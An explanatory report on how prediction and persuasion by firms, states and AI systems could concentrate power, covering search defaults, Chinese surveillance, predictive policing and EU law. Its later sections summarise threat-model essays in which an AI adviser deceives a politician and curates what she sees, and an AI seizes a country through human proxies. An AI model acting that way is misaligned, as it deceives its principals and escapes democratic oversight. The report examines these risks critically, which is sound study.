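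In September 2025, a US court that had found that Google illegally maintained a search monopoly ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The court did not stop Google from paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Enforcers want the appeals court to reverse that part of the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google can use the profits from its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, and both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports.

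### The scarcest asset

The dispute over defaults is about Google paying to be the search engine that people see first, rather than about data or models. Many people never change the default. This fits with Klein and colleagues' conclusion that sharing data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not sufficient.

Attention differs from the other assets because nobody can copy it. A company can give a rival its model or its records and still have them, but a person who spends an hour on one feed can't spend that hour on another. Attention also produces the other assets. Users who return every day supply new data and can be included in experiments, and a rival can't get either benefit from a copy of last year's logs.

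The ability to run experiments is probably the next scarcest, because outsiders can buy it only in small amounts, through survey panels and advertising platforms. Data rank third because they are valuable mainly when fresh or rare, and models are the easiest to replace.

A company can lose its lead in attention, as Yahoo did when Google overtook it after it had led the search market in the 1990s, though this happened before either company had decades of click data. Cliqz partly made up for its lack of search data with a browser extension that anonymously recorded what its users searched for on Google and Bing. This gave it data from its rivals' services, but only from people who had chosen to install its software.

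The European order will help test this ranking. If it survives Google's appeal, small search engines should get better at rare searches. If they improve and still attract few new users, a lack of data was not the main reason they had so few.

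## What do states gain from predicting their citizens' behaviour?

A state can order people to supply data about themselves, whereas a firm has to attract them first. A state can also act on a prediction by force, which makes accuracy less important. An advertiser with a poor model wastes its own money, but a government with one can still arrest everyone on its list, and most of the harm falls on the people listed by mistake.

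A state can sometimes act against its critics without a predictive model. During the pandemic, Chinese residents carried a colour-coded health pass on their phones, and a red code could confine them to their homes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red in 2022 to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) cites research finding that the listed voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

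Governments use data about citizens in at least four ways, and success at one is little evidence of success at another.

| Use | What the state wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Who is this? | Matching a face in a crowd to a photograph on file |
| Event forecasting | Where and when will something happen? | Expecting protests on an anniversary |
| Individual scoring | What is this person likely to do? | Ranking residents by their risk of shooting someone |
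| Tailored propaganda | What would change this person's mind? | Writing different posts for different voters |

A camera system can recognise a known activist without predicting what she will do next. Forecasting unrest across a city is easier than forecasting one resident's behaviour, and may require only a calendar. Xu cites a study by the political scientist Rory Truex, who found that the Chinese government anticipates the events around which protesters are likely to gather and represses dissent beforehand.

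### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control concerns facial recognition, which is mainly a tool for identification. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They picked out purchases from facial-recognition firms by local police and other security agencies. One city police department's contract specified a system covering at least 30 million people.

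The researchers first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

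It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect in prefectures where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors.

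Here β₂ is the effect of favourable weather in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and β₃ is the change in that effect for each additional standard deviation of AI. The estimates are 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so favourable weather brought a quarter fewer extra incidents in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI than average. This estimate is imprecise, and the reduction could be anything from almost zero to about a half, given the standard error.

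AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the possibility that prefectures with more AI are just better run. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest either, although cameras combined with facial recognition seemed to do more than facial recognition alone. But the police did not acquire AI at random, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have tightened control in other ways too. The study also has no data on what the police did with the software. They may have tracked suspects, or people may have stayed at home because they knew that cameras could recognise them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

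### The autocrat's information problem

Rulers who punish criticism have trouble finding out who opposes them, because people hide their views. Political scientists call this the autocrat's information problem. Xu argues that digital surveillance eases it and that citizens end up worse off.

In Xu's theory, a protest needs a few committed opponents to organise it and many moderates to join. A ruler who cannot tell the two apart does best to placate the moderates with welfare and public services for everyone. If surveillance reveals who the organisers are, arresting them is cheaper.

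Suppose a ruler can prevent an uprising by spending 100 on welfare. Trying to arrest the organisers costs only 40, but if the police miss them, an uprising will cost the ruler another 200. If the police find them with probability *q*, arrests cost 40 + 200(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 100 when *q* is above 0.7. If *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the ruler will therefore cut welfare and start making arrests, even though nobody has become more rebellious.

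Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different places at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

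About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. Counties in the early prefectures later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties in the later ones, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. In the second phase, pilot counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. This is only about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties, but it is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 per county.

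These results fit the theory, although human rights organisations compiled the lists of prisoners and must have missed some. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that by then the police may have arrested most of the active dissidents, or people may have learned to hide, but the data do not show which.

The main reply to Xu's argument is based on the second possibility. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system trained on data from frightened people learns from evasive and censored signals. People use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and what the model has learned about an opponent goes out of date.

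Arrests can make a ruler's opponents harder to identify. Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 residents oppose the government, and that 80% of opponents and 5% of everyone else post complaints online. The police then find 80 opponents among 125 people who complain, so 64% of their suspects are opponents. After a wave of arrests, only 10% of opponents and 2% of the others still complain. The police now find ten opponents among 28 suspects, or 36%, and miss the other 90.

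But public complaints have also fallen from 125 to 28, and a ruler may value that silence more than the lost information. People who cannot see that others share their views find it hard to organise. However, discontent can build up unseen until something brings everyone out at once. Some data are also harder to falsify than opinions. A dissident can praise the government online, but she cannot easily hide her location from the phone network if she carries a phone.

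Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the Chinese protests of November 2022 as a failure of surveillance. Demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and the government soon dropped most of its covid restrictions. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop them from defying the dress code, and in January 2026 millions protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

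These cases show that surveillance does not make a government safe from mass anger. They are weaker evidence that it fails to prevent smaller protests, because nobody knows how many more there would have been without it. A system for finding organisers is of little use when a policy such as lockdown angers much of the population at once. Xu's theory and the reply can both be right if surveillance suppresses everyday dissent but leaves the ruler more exposed to a rare, sudden revolt.

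### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved. Its most extreme documented use is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and sends officers the names of people to investigate.

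Human Rights Watch obtained the police's mobile app and had a security company reverse-engineer it. The organisation reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. It also flagged people for officers to look into if they used more electricity than normal or often avoided their own front door. Many of these rules have no clear connection to terrorism, which the authorities cite to justify the system.

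The platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, according to leaked police bulletins published by the investigative journalists' network ICIJ. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706, together two-thirds of the list. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. They could not find some of the others. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication" and said the camps were vocational training centres set up to prevent terrorism.

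A separate leaked list gives reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people in Aksu prefecture. The reason given for one woman was that she had received four calls from a foreign number. When researchers rang it, her sister answered. Others were listed for travelling to another city, repeatedly switching off their phones or being born after 1980. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found that officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of cases, and accused none of those people of committing or planning violence.

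None of this shows that the platform could predict violence, since nobody knows what the detainees would have done if officials had left them alone. An official also told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas, and that officers filled them by detaining drunkards and people they considered lazy. So the political leadership created the demand for detainees, and the platform supplied names quickly and made the choice of whom to detain look scientific.

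The platform also let the leadership supervise its own staff, since the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. But the same official described asking villagers leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recording that all was well, because there were too many alerts to investigate properly. The information problem therefore exists inside the state as well, since officials who fear their superiors have reasons to enter false data, just as citizens do.

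### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate scanning a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches about ten threats, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one in every thousand people it flags is a threat.

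In general, the share of flagged people who are real threats is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of threats in the population, *s* is the share of threats that the system catches and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. Police can reduce false alarms by demanding a higher score before they act, but they then miss more of the real threats. The table uses invented figures for the two stricter settings.

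| Setting | Threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Stricter | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Very strict | 2 | 10 | 17% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and argue that no amount of computing power can remove it. That claim is too strong in principle, because a system that flagged only one innocent person in a million would raise one false alarm in this example. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would cut 10,000 false alarms to about 100. In practice the checks are unlikely to be independent, because both may flag the same innocent person for having an unusual life. It is also very hard to train a model to recognise something from only a few examples.

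The dilemma also constrains only a government that minds detaining innocent people, or fears how those people and their families will react. An official document in Xinjiang stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A leadership that wants to intimidate a whole population may find 10,000 false alarms acceptable or even useful.

False positives are less of a problem for identification when police already suspect one man and compare his face with a single photograph, because they are not searching a million people for a rare threat. The problem returns when police scan a crowd for anyone on a watch list, since almost no one in the crowd is on it.

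### Chicago's list

Democracies have tried scoring individuals too. Chicago's police department spent ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants on models that estimated each person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The best-known model produced the Strategic Subject List. Police and outreach workers visited some people with high scores to offer help and warn them of the consequences of breaking the law.

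Shootings are rare enough for the false-alarm problem to arise even in a violent year. Chicago, a city of about 2.7 million, had 773 homicides in 2016, so the average resident's chance of being killed that year was about one in 3,500. Even if a model could pick out people with 20 times that risk, only about six in every thousand people on its list would be killed that year.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND study, evaluated the 2013 pilot. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than a comparison group, Digital Trends reported, so being on the list did not protect them. This doesn't mean that the list was no better than chance at finding people in danger, because the researchers had chosen a comparison group with similar risks. People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting,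 perhaps because officers used the list to look for suspects.

The Chicago police objected in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) that RAND had covered only the first phase of the project, but later versions did not resolve the doubts. In January 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* listed unreliable scores, improperly trained officers and a lack of controls among the problems. By then the department had decided to stop using the models.

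KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that scores had also appeared in arrest records, and that police used them to choose people for targeted raids. The list was meant partly to protect people, but police had come to use it as a list of suspects. Outsiders could find this out because a newspaper fought a long legal battle for a version of the list and an independent inspector could examine the programme, two protections that residents of Xinjiang lack.

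### Propaganda and bought data

States can also use predictions to persuade. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that they say built a system to profile people and generate propaganda tailored to them. The documents cover work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the company had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

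The documents are evidence of intent and data collection, but they include no controlled test of whether the messages changed anyone's mind. In most of the experiments on personalisation, messages tailored to the reader were little more persuasive than a good general message. AI may help propagandists more by making thousands of convincing accounts cheap to run than by tailoring messages. A government that controls domestic media can do without tailoring because it can decide what everyone sees. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that Chinese rules require chatbots such as DeepSeek to reflect "core socialist values", and that DeepSeek censors discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

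Governments can often buy data that they are not allowed to simply seize. Apps and advertising companies sell location records and other personal details to data brokers, whose customers include US police and intelligence agencies. A panel advising the US Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that such data cover nearly everyone and are the kind that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person.

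AI makes these purchases more useful. An analyst could already follow one phone from a clinic to a home address, but following millions of them took too many analysts. A language model that can read records and write a summary of each person can do much of that work, even if it doesn't forecast anyone's behaviour particularly well.

### How firms and states strengthen or check each other

Singh and Reuel argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. Both sides gain from China's police contracts. Beraja and colleagues found that in the two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a facial-recognition firm produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Some of the new products were for shops and other commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting.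 A likely reason is that police contracts give firms money and access to government data, which they can reuse in other products. A state can thus give favoured firms data that their competitors cannot get by attracting users.

States can also secure a company's cooperation through ownership. The company that supplied Xinjiang's policing platform belongs to a state-owned military contractor, so it had little scope to refuse. Private firms have more freedom to refuse, and they sometimes weaken a government's control unintentionally. Facebook and Instagram carried dissent and uncensored news to Russians until the government banned both in 2022. The ban shows how easily a state can remove such a check within its own borders.

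A US dispute tested whether a company could limit how the government uses its AI models. In early 2026 the defence department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

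OpenAI reached an agreement with the department during the dispute and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Such terms matter most where surveillance is legal, as it can be when agencies buy data instead of collecting it. But one supplier's refusal restrains a government only if other suppliers also refuse or the government needs that supplier's product. Models are easier to replace than data, and a government can run an openly released model on its own computers without anyone's permission. A phone company or platform that refused to hand over its users' records would be a stronger obstacle, unless the government could compel it to do so or buy the same records elsewhere.

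## How could influence become lasting, concentrated power?

The effects of persuasion usually fade within months. A company or party gains lasting power from them only if it uses them before they fade to win something more durable, such as an office, a new electoral law or control of the courts. A small effect at the right moment can therefore matter more than a large one at another time.

### Hadshar's argument

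Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has made one of the most detailed cases that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Hadshar describes three processes that could reinforce one another. In a power grab, a small group uses AI to seize an institution, for example through a military coup. Economic forces could make a few companies so rich that governments depend on them more than on ordinary taxpayers. And "epistemic interference" could leave most people unable to understand what is happening or to organise against it.

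Influence based on prediction falls mainly under epistemic interference, which Hadshar considers the least studied of these processes. Epistemic interference includes persuasion campaigns, secrecy, AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and change too fast for people to follow. Hadshar thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power by itself.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar sketched how a country could keep holding elections that no longer mattered. In this scenario, party insiders use AI systems from big technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Voters no longer have jobs, so they pick whoever offers the best state benefits. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

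This forecast depends on AI becoming able to do most human work. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would worry only about moderate concentration of a kind seen before.

She also gives reasons why extreme concentration could last. Past dictatorships fell partly because rivals conquered or outperformed them, or because the dictator died. A single global power would have no rivals, and AI systems could keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the economic and military work. These reasons are speculative, because no past regime had such technology.

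### Control of information in past power grabs

Hadshar (2026) argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that history gives a starting estimate of how much control of information matters. Governments that dismantle democracy usually target the media. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Media censorship is the most common tactic, used by 32 of the 44 governments. The report calls free speech "often the first 'domino' to fall" (quoted by KEYT). But Hadshar notes that Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt put the capture of courts and law enforcement first.

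Hadshar cites Naunihal Singh's view that coups are coordination games. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so he joins if he expects the others to join. Plotters who seize the broadcasting station can announce that they have already won, which may help them win by leading officers to expect that others will join.

The censorship figures do not show how well censorship works, because they do not compare governments that censored the media with similar ones that did not. Censorship also removes competing messages, whereas most experiments on AI persuasion measure the effect of adding a message.

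Hungary shows both the strength and the limits of information control. *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (Political Capital, 2026) describes Viktor Orbán's government as an "informational autocracy", which kept power by controlling information rather than by violence. His party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority four times between 2010 and 2022. In April 2026 it lost to the opposition party Tisza by 37.8% to 53.6%, with nearly all ballots counted, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*.

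Political Capital attributes Orbán's defeat to falling living standards, scandals and an opposition that organised across the country and met voters in person. The result surprised even the regime's elite, who were trapped in their own information bubble. Control of information may have helped Orbán stay in office for 16 years, but it could not convince people that they were better off when their living standards had fallen.

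Hadshar proposes protecting public knowledge. If people understood their own interests, she argues, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a majority in parliament or a referendum for measures that harm most people. Courts and legislators would also resist more, because they respond to public opinion. She recommends tools that trace where a claim came from or help journalists investigate public sources. Developers could build these without waiting for legislation, and some would help even if only a few influential people used them.

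Hadshar wrote this as a deliberately one-sided case, in half an hour. She accepts that a very strong executive could ignore public opinion or collude with powerful private interests. She also told Qureshi that tools for helping citizens coordinate could help people plan a coup.

### What a 1% effect does to an election

Suppose a chatbot reaches 30% of voters and moves 1% of them from party B to party A. Party A gains 0.3% of all votes and party B loses 0.3%, so the margin between them changes by 0.6 percentage points. In general,

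change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × share of those reached who switch.

The 1% comes from Velez and colleagues' field experiment on covert persuasion. It is an average over everyone assigned to the steered chatbot, including people to whom it never mentioned the subject, so "reached" here means only that someone uses the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the steering may have had no effect or backfired. The table shows the change in margin, in points, for different levels of reach and true effect.

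| Voters reached | Effect of −1.6% | No effect | Effect of 1% | Effect of 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 30% | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 60% | −1.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

If party B has a chatbot with the same reach and effect, the margin does not change. If B's chatbot reaches only 20% of voters while A's reaches 30%, and both have an effect of 1%, A keeps an advantage of 0.2 points.

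These figures probably overstate the effect on party choice, because people hold firmer views on parties than on basic income. But a company that persuaded voters openly would need to reach far fewer of them, because a single open conversation in the same experiment had an effect of 21 points. If party loyalties were as easy to shift, which is unlikely, such conversations with 1.4% of voters just before they voted would also change the margin by 0.6 points.

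A 0.6-point change in the margin rarely decides a single contest. If party A's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory, the change turns defeat into victory 3% of the time (0.6 ÷ 20). But in a parliament with 400 districts whose margins vary in the same way, it would win A about 12 extra seats. Those seats could decide who governs after a close election. A 0.6-point change would have made no difference in Hungary, where the gap was almost 16 points.

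### Persuading a few officials

Suppose a bill is heading for defeat in a chamber of 100 members, by 51 votes to 49. A company that wants the bill to pass needs to change only two minds, but an effect of 1% is almost useless. If the company tries to persuade ten wavering opponents and has an independent 1% chance of success with each, the chance that at least two switch is 0.4%. If its chance of success with each is 20%, the chance that at least two switch is 62%.

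Small effects add up reliably over millions of voters but not over ten legislators. A persuader who targets a few officials needs a much larger effect on each, but can also spend much more time and money on each. Hadshar imagines AI lobbying every member of Congress individually, with offers of money and of help with re-election. Such deals could change a member's vote without changing the member's opinion. She told Qureshi that journalists and judges may also be more important checks on power than the general public.

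*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a less visible method, in which an AI adviser that has been right many times tells a politician that a long-serving aide is secretly undermining her. The AI also summarises her documents and helps decide which ones she sees. When she asks for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest available. The essay assumes that the AI is pursuing its own aims or is secretly loyal to someone else, and that nobody has put safeguards in place.

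A commenter on the essay objects that human advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. The author replies that a human adviser influences few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could advise many of them at once and control much of the information they receive. A rival AI might expose its lies, but the author doubts that officials would always listen, or that the AIs would always work against each other.

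The new danger in this scenario is that many officials could depend on the same source. If 60 of the 100 members use one assistant, their mistakes are no longer independent, and a single hidden instruction could push all 60 in the same direction. The experiments on voters and paid volunteers are a poor guide to how well this would work, because officials have staff and opponents, and have reputations to protect.

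### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did it with human abilities, so a somewhat more capable AI could do it through human proxies. It could support many of them, drop those who made no progress and wait for a crisis. Or it could win over the head of an AI company, whose products already reach a vast number of people. The essay is about an AI that wants power for itself, but people who controlled such an AI could use the same methods.

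The essay answers a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people notice anyone gaining too much power and push back. It replies that this resistance has often failed during crises, and that rapid change due to AI could cause such a crisis.

The historical examples show that such a takeover is possible, but not that anyone can reliably achieve one. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. Supporting many proxies would help if their chances were independent. With 100 proxies who each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. But many of them would need the same rare crisis, and every extra plot adds another chance of discovery. If each of the 100 plots had a 2% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 87%.

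AI was slightly more persuasive than elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though most of its effect faded within months. Past dictators needed followers who stayed loyal for years and took risks for them, which requires much more than changing someone's answer to a policy question.

The essay's evidence for deeper influence is "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots and sometimes wreck their lives. These cases suggest that some people are very susceptible, though according to the essay they are probably more mentally ill than average. The cases do not show that anyone could organise such people to pursue a common goal.

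### What elites might do with cheap persuasion

Even if persuasion is cheap, the public may not end up agreeing with its rulers. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but each additional percentage point costs more than the last. The elite also knows it may want a different policy in future.

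Suppose 80% of people support policy A, which the elite also wants this year. Next year the elite is equally likely to want A or the opposite policy, B, and getting its way then is worth 400. Shifting opinion by *x* points costs *x*². The table shows the elite's expected gain next year minus its expected spending on persuasion, both at this cost and when persuasion costs a quarter as much.

| Plan | Full cost | Quarter of the cost |
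|---|---|---|
| Never shift opinion | 200 | 200 |
| Shift 30 points next year if it wants B | −50 | 287.5 |
| Shift 10 points now, and 20 more next year if it wants B | 100 | 325 |

When persuasion is at full cost, the elite does best to leave opinion alone. At a quarter of that cost, it does best to start weakening support for A now, even though it currently agrees with the majority. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion there faster when persuasion is cheaper. A divided public is useful to the elite because a small shift in opinion is then enough to change the policy.

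A rival can exploit a divided public too. If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, the one in office may try to build a majority so large that the other could not profit from reversing it. In the example, a majority of 70% is enough, because moving opinion back 20 points would cost the rival 20², or 400, which is as much as it would gain. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the majority would have to be 90%. Below about a sixth of the original cost, the rival could profit from reversing any majority. In Kunievsky's simulations, very cheap persuasion therefore leads the rivals to move the public back towards an even split.

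The model assumes that elites can buy any change in opinion they can afford, and that citizens never notice or resist. It cannot show that AI will make persuasion this cheap. But close votes do not prove that power is widely shared, since in this model the elite could get its way every year while the public remained evenly divided.

### Rivals, suspicion and force

Rivals cancel out each other's influence only when they want opposite things. Two AI companies might support different parties but both oppose a tax on computing power, and neither would have a reason to counter the other's influence on that issue. Competition can also weaken anyone who lacks the technology. If two large parties with chatbots each take 0.3% of the vote from a small party without one, the margin between the large parties stays the same, but the small party loses 0.6% of the vote.

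One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI to spread power more evenly, because more people could compete at persuasion. Another replies that a small group could own the expensive machines that run the best AI. Who is right depends partly on whether cheap models remain nearly as persuasive as the best ones.

Users could also limit a chatbot's influence by leaving when they notice that it is trying to persuade them. Stronger persuasion is much easier to notice. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them rose by 1.55 standard deviations with the open conversation and by 0.13 with the covert version.

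In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar replies that people would probably abandon a grossly biased system but might keep using a mildly biased one. They might also have little choice if they needed AI to keep up with the amount of new information. This reply is strongest where all the available systems share the same bias, because switching would not help.

Persuasion may also matter much less than automated labour and force. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, argues that loyal AI agents would remove this obstacle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that one person could eventually have millions of superintelligent AI systems helping to seize power, for example by developing new weapons. Hadshar told Qureshi that she expects power to concentrate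 mainly because most people's labour would lose its value.

The best reply to this objection is that influence could matter most before machines can do the work of soldiers and officials. Until then, anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Influence could secure that cooperation and delay laws that would keep automated forces under shared control. State surveillance could help by identifying likely opponents. Once a small group commanded an automated army, it would have much less need to persuade anyone.

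### When small effects accumulate

Long exposure adds up only if the effects last. Suppose steering adds *e* points of influence each month, and a fraction *d* of the existing effect survives to the next month. The total then levels off at

*e* / (1 − *d*).

If about 40% of persuasion's effect survives each month, as with GPT-4o in the levers study, and each month adds 1 point, the total levels off at about 1.7 points. If 90% survived each month, the total would level off at 10 points. Persuasion may not fade at a constant rate, but the calculation helps to explain why months of steering might achieve little. Influence lasts longer when it changes what people see afterwards, as on X, where users kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

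Influence is also harder to counter if most voters get their information from a single company, because no rival of equal reach can cancel it out and suspicious users have nowhere else to go. Without an outside audit, opponents may not know there is a bias to counter. Even a small one could then continue through several elections, whereas if it were discovered, the company would face bad publicity and perhaps a response from rivals.

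The power to change the rules can turn a brief advantage into a lasting one. Suppose a party uses persuasion to win an election by 0.6 points, then redraws the districts so that it can win a majority of seats with 48% of the vote in a two-party contest. It can now lose the popular vote by almost four points and stay in power, even if the effect of the persuasion has faded completely, because the new districts remain in place.

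Orbán rewrote Hungary's electoral rules from 2010 onwards. One of them adds winning candidates' surplus district votes to their party's national total, which helped his party, Fidesz, while it was the largest. When Tisza overtook Fidesz in 2026, the rule helped Tisza instead, as The Parliament Magazine's *A landslide in Hungary, a lift for the EU* reports.

Control of appointments was harder to undo. People loyal to Orbán still led the highest court, the prosecutor's office and the media authority after the election. Political Capital noted that if they refused to resign, Tisza could remove them by amending the constitution, but only because it had won two-thirds of the seats. A party with a narrower victory would have had to govern alongside them. The same majority also allows Tisza to entrench itself, and Political Capital argues that the regime will have genuinely changed only if the new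 government replaces Orbán's loyalists with independent people.

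## What does current law forbid, and how far does it lag?

Current law forbids some harmful uses of behavioural prediction, but mostly to protect people as consumers, criminal suspects or subjects of personal data. A company that quietly shifts its users' political opinions may break no rule that a regulator could easily enforce. New legislation has also lagged behind AI by years, but much of the gap comes from slow enforcement and deliberate exemptions, which passing laws faster would not fix.

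### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Its four bans concerning prediction and influence have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

| Ban | What a regulator must show | What remains legal |
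|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Open persuasion, ordinary advertising |
| Exploiting vulnerability | An AI system exploits someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Exploiting other weaknesses, unless another ban applies |
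| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personal characteristics leads to treatment that is disproportionate, or that has nothing to do with where the data came from | Credit scores and fraud checks that use relevant data |
| Crime prediction | An AI system predicts that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts for places, and help for officers who already have verifiable facts |

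*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out how the Commission interprets these bans, though courts have the final say. The manipulation ban does not require intent. It can cover a system that unintentionally learned manipulative techniques in training, so it could apply to a recommender system that learned to change its users' preferences. But a minor effect on behaviour is not enough. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

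The ban on exploiting vulnerability leaves out loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. If a company predicts from a woman's messages that she is lonely and uses that prediction to sell her things, a regulator would have to rely on the broader manipulation ban and prove that the company used a manipulative or deceptive technique.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment added two bans aimed at AI-generated sexual images, which took effect on 2 December. It also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Under these duties, makers must manage risks and allow for human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement covers AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes systems intended to influence elections or voting.

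### Data, platforms and political advertising

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Data that reveal political opinions or health get extra protection. People can stop companies from using their data for direct marketing and, with some exceptions, can object when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a large social network needs consent to personalise advertisements with extensive data on what its users do elsewhere.

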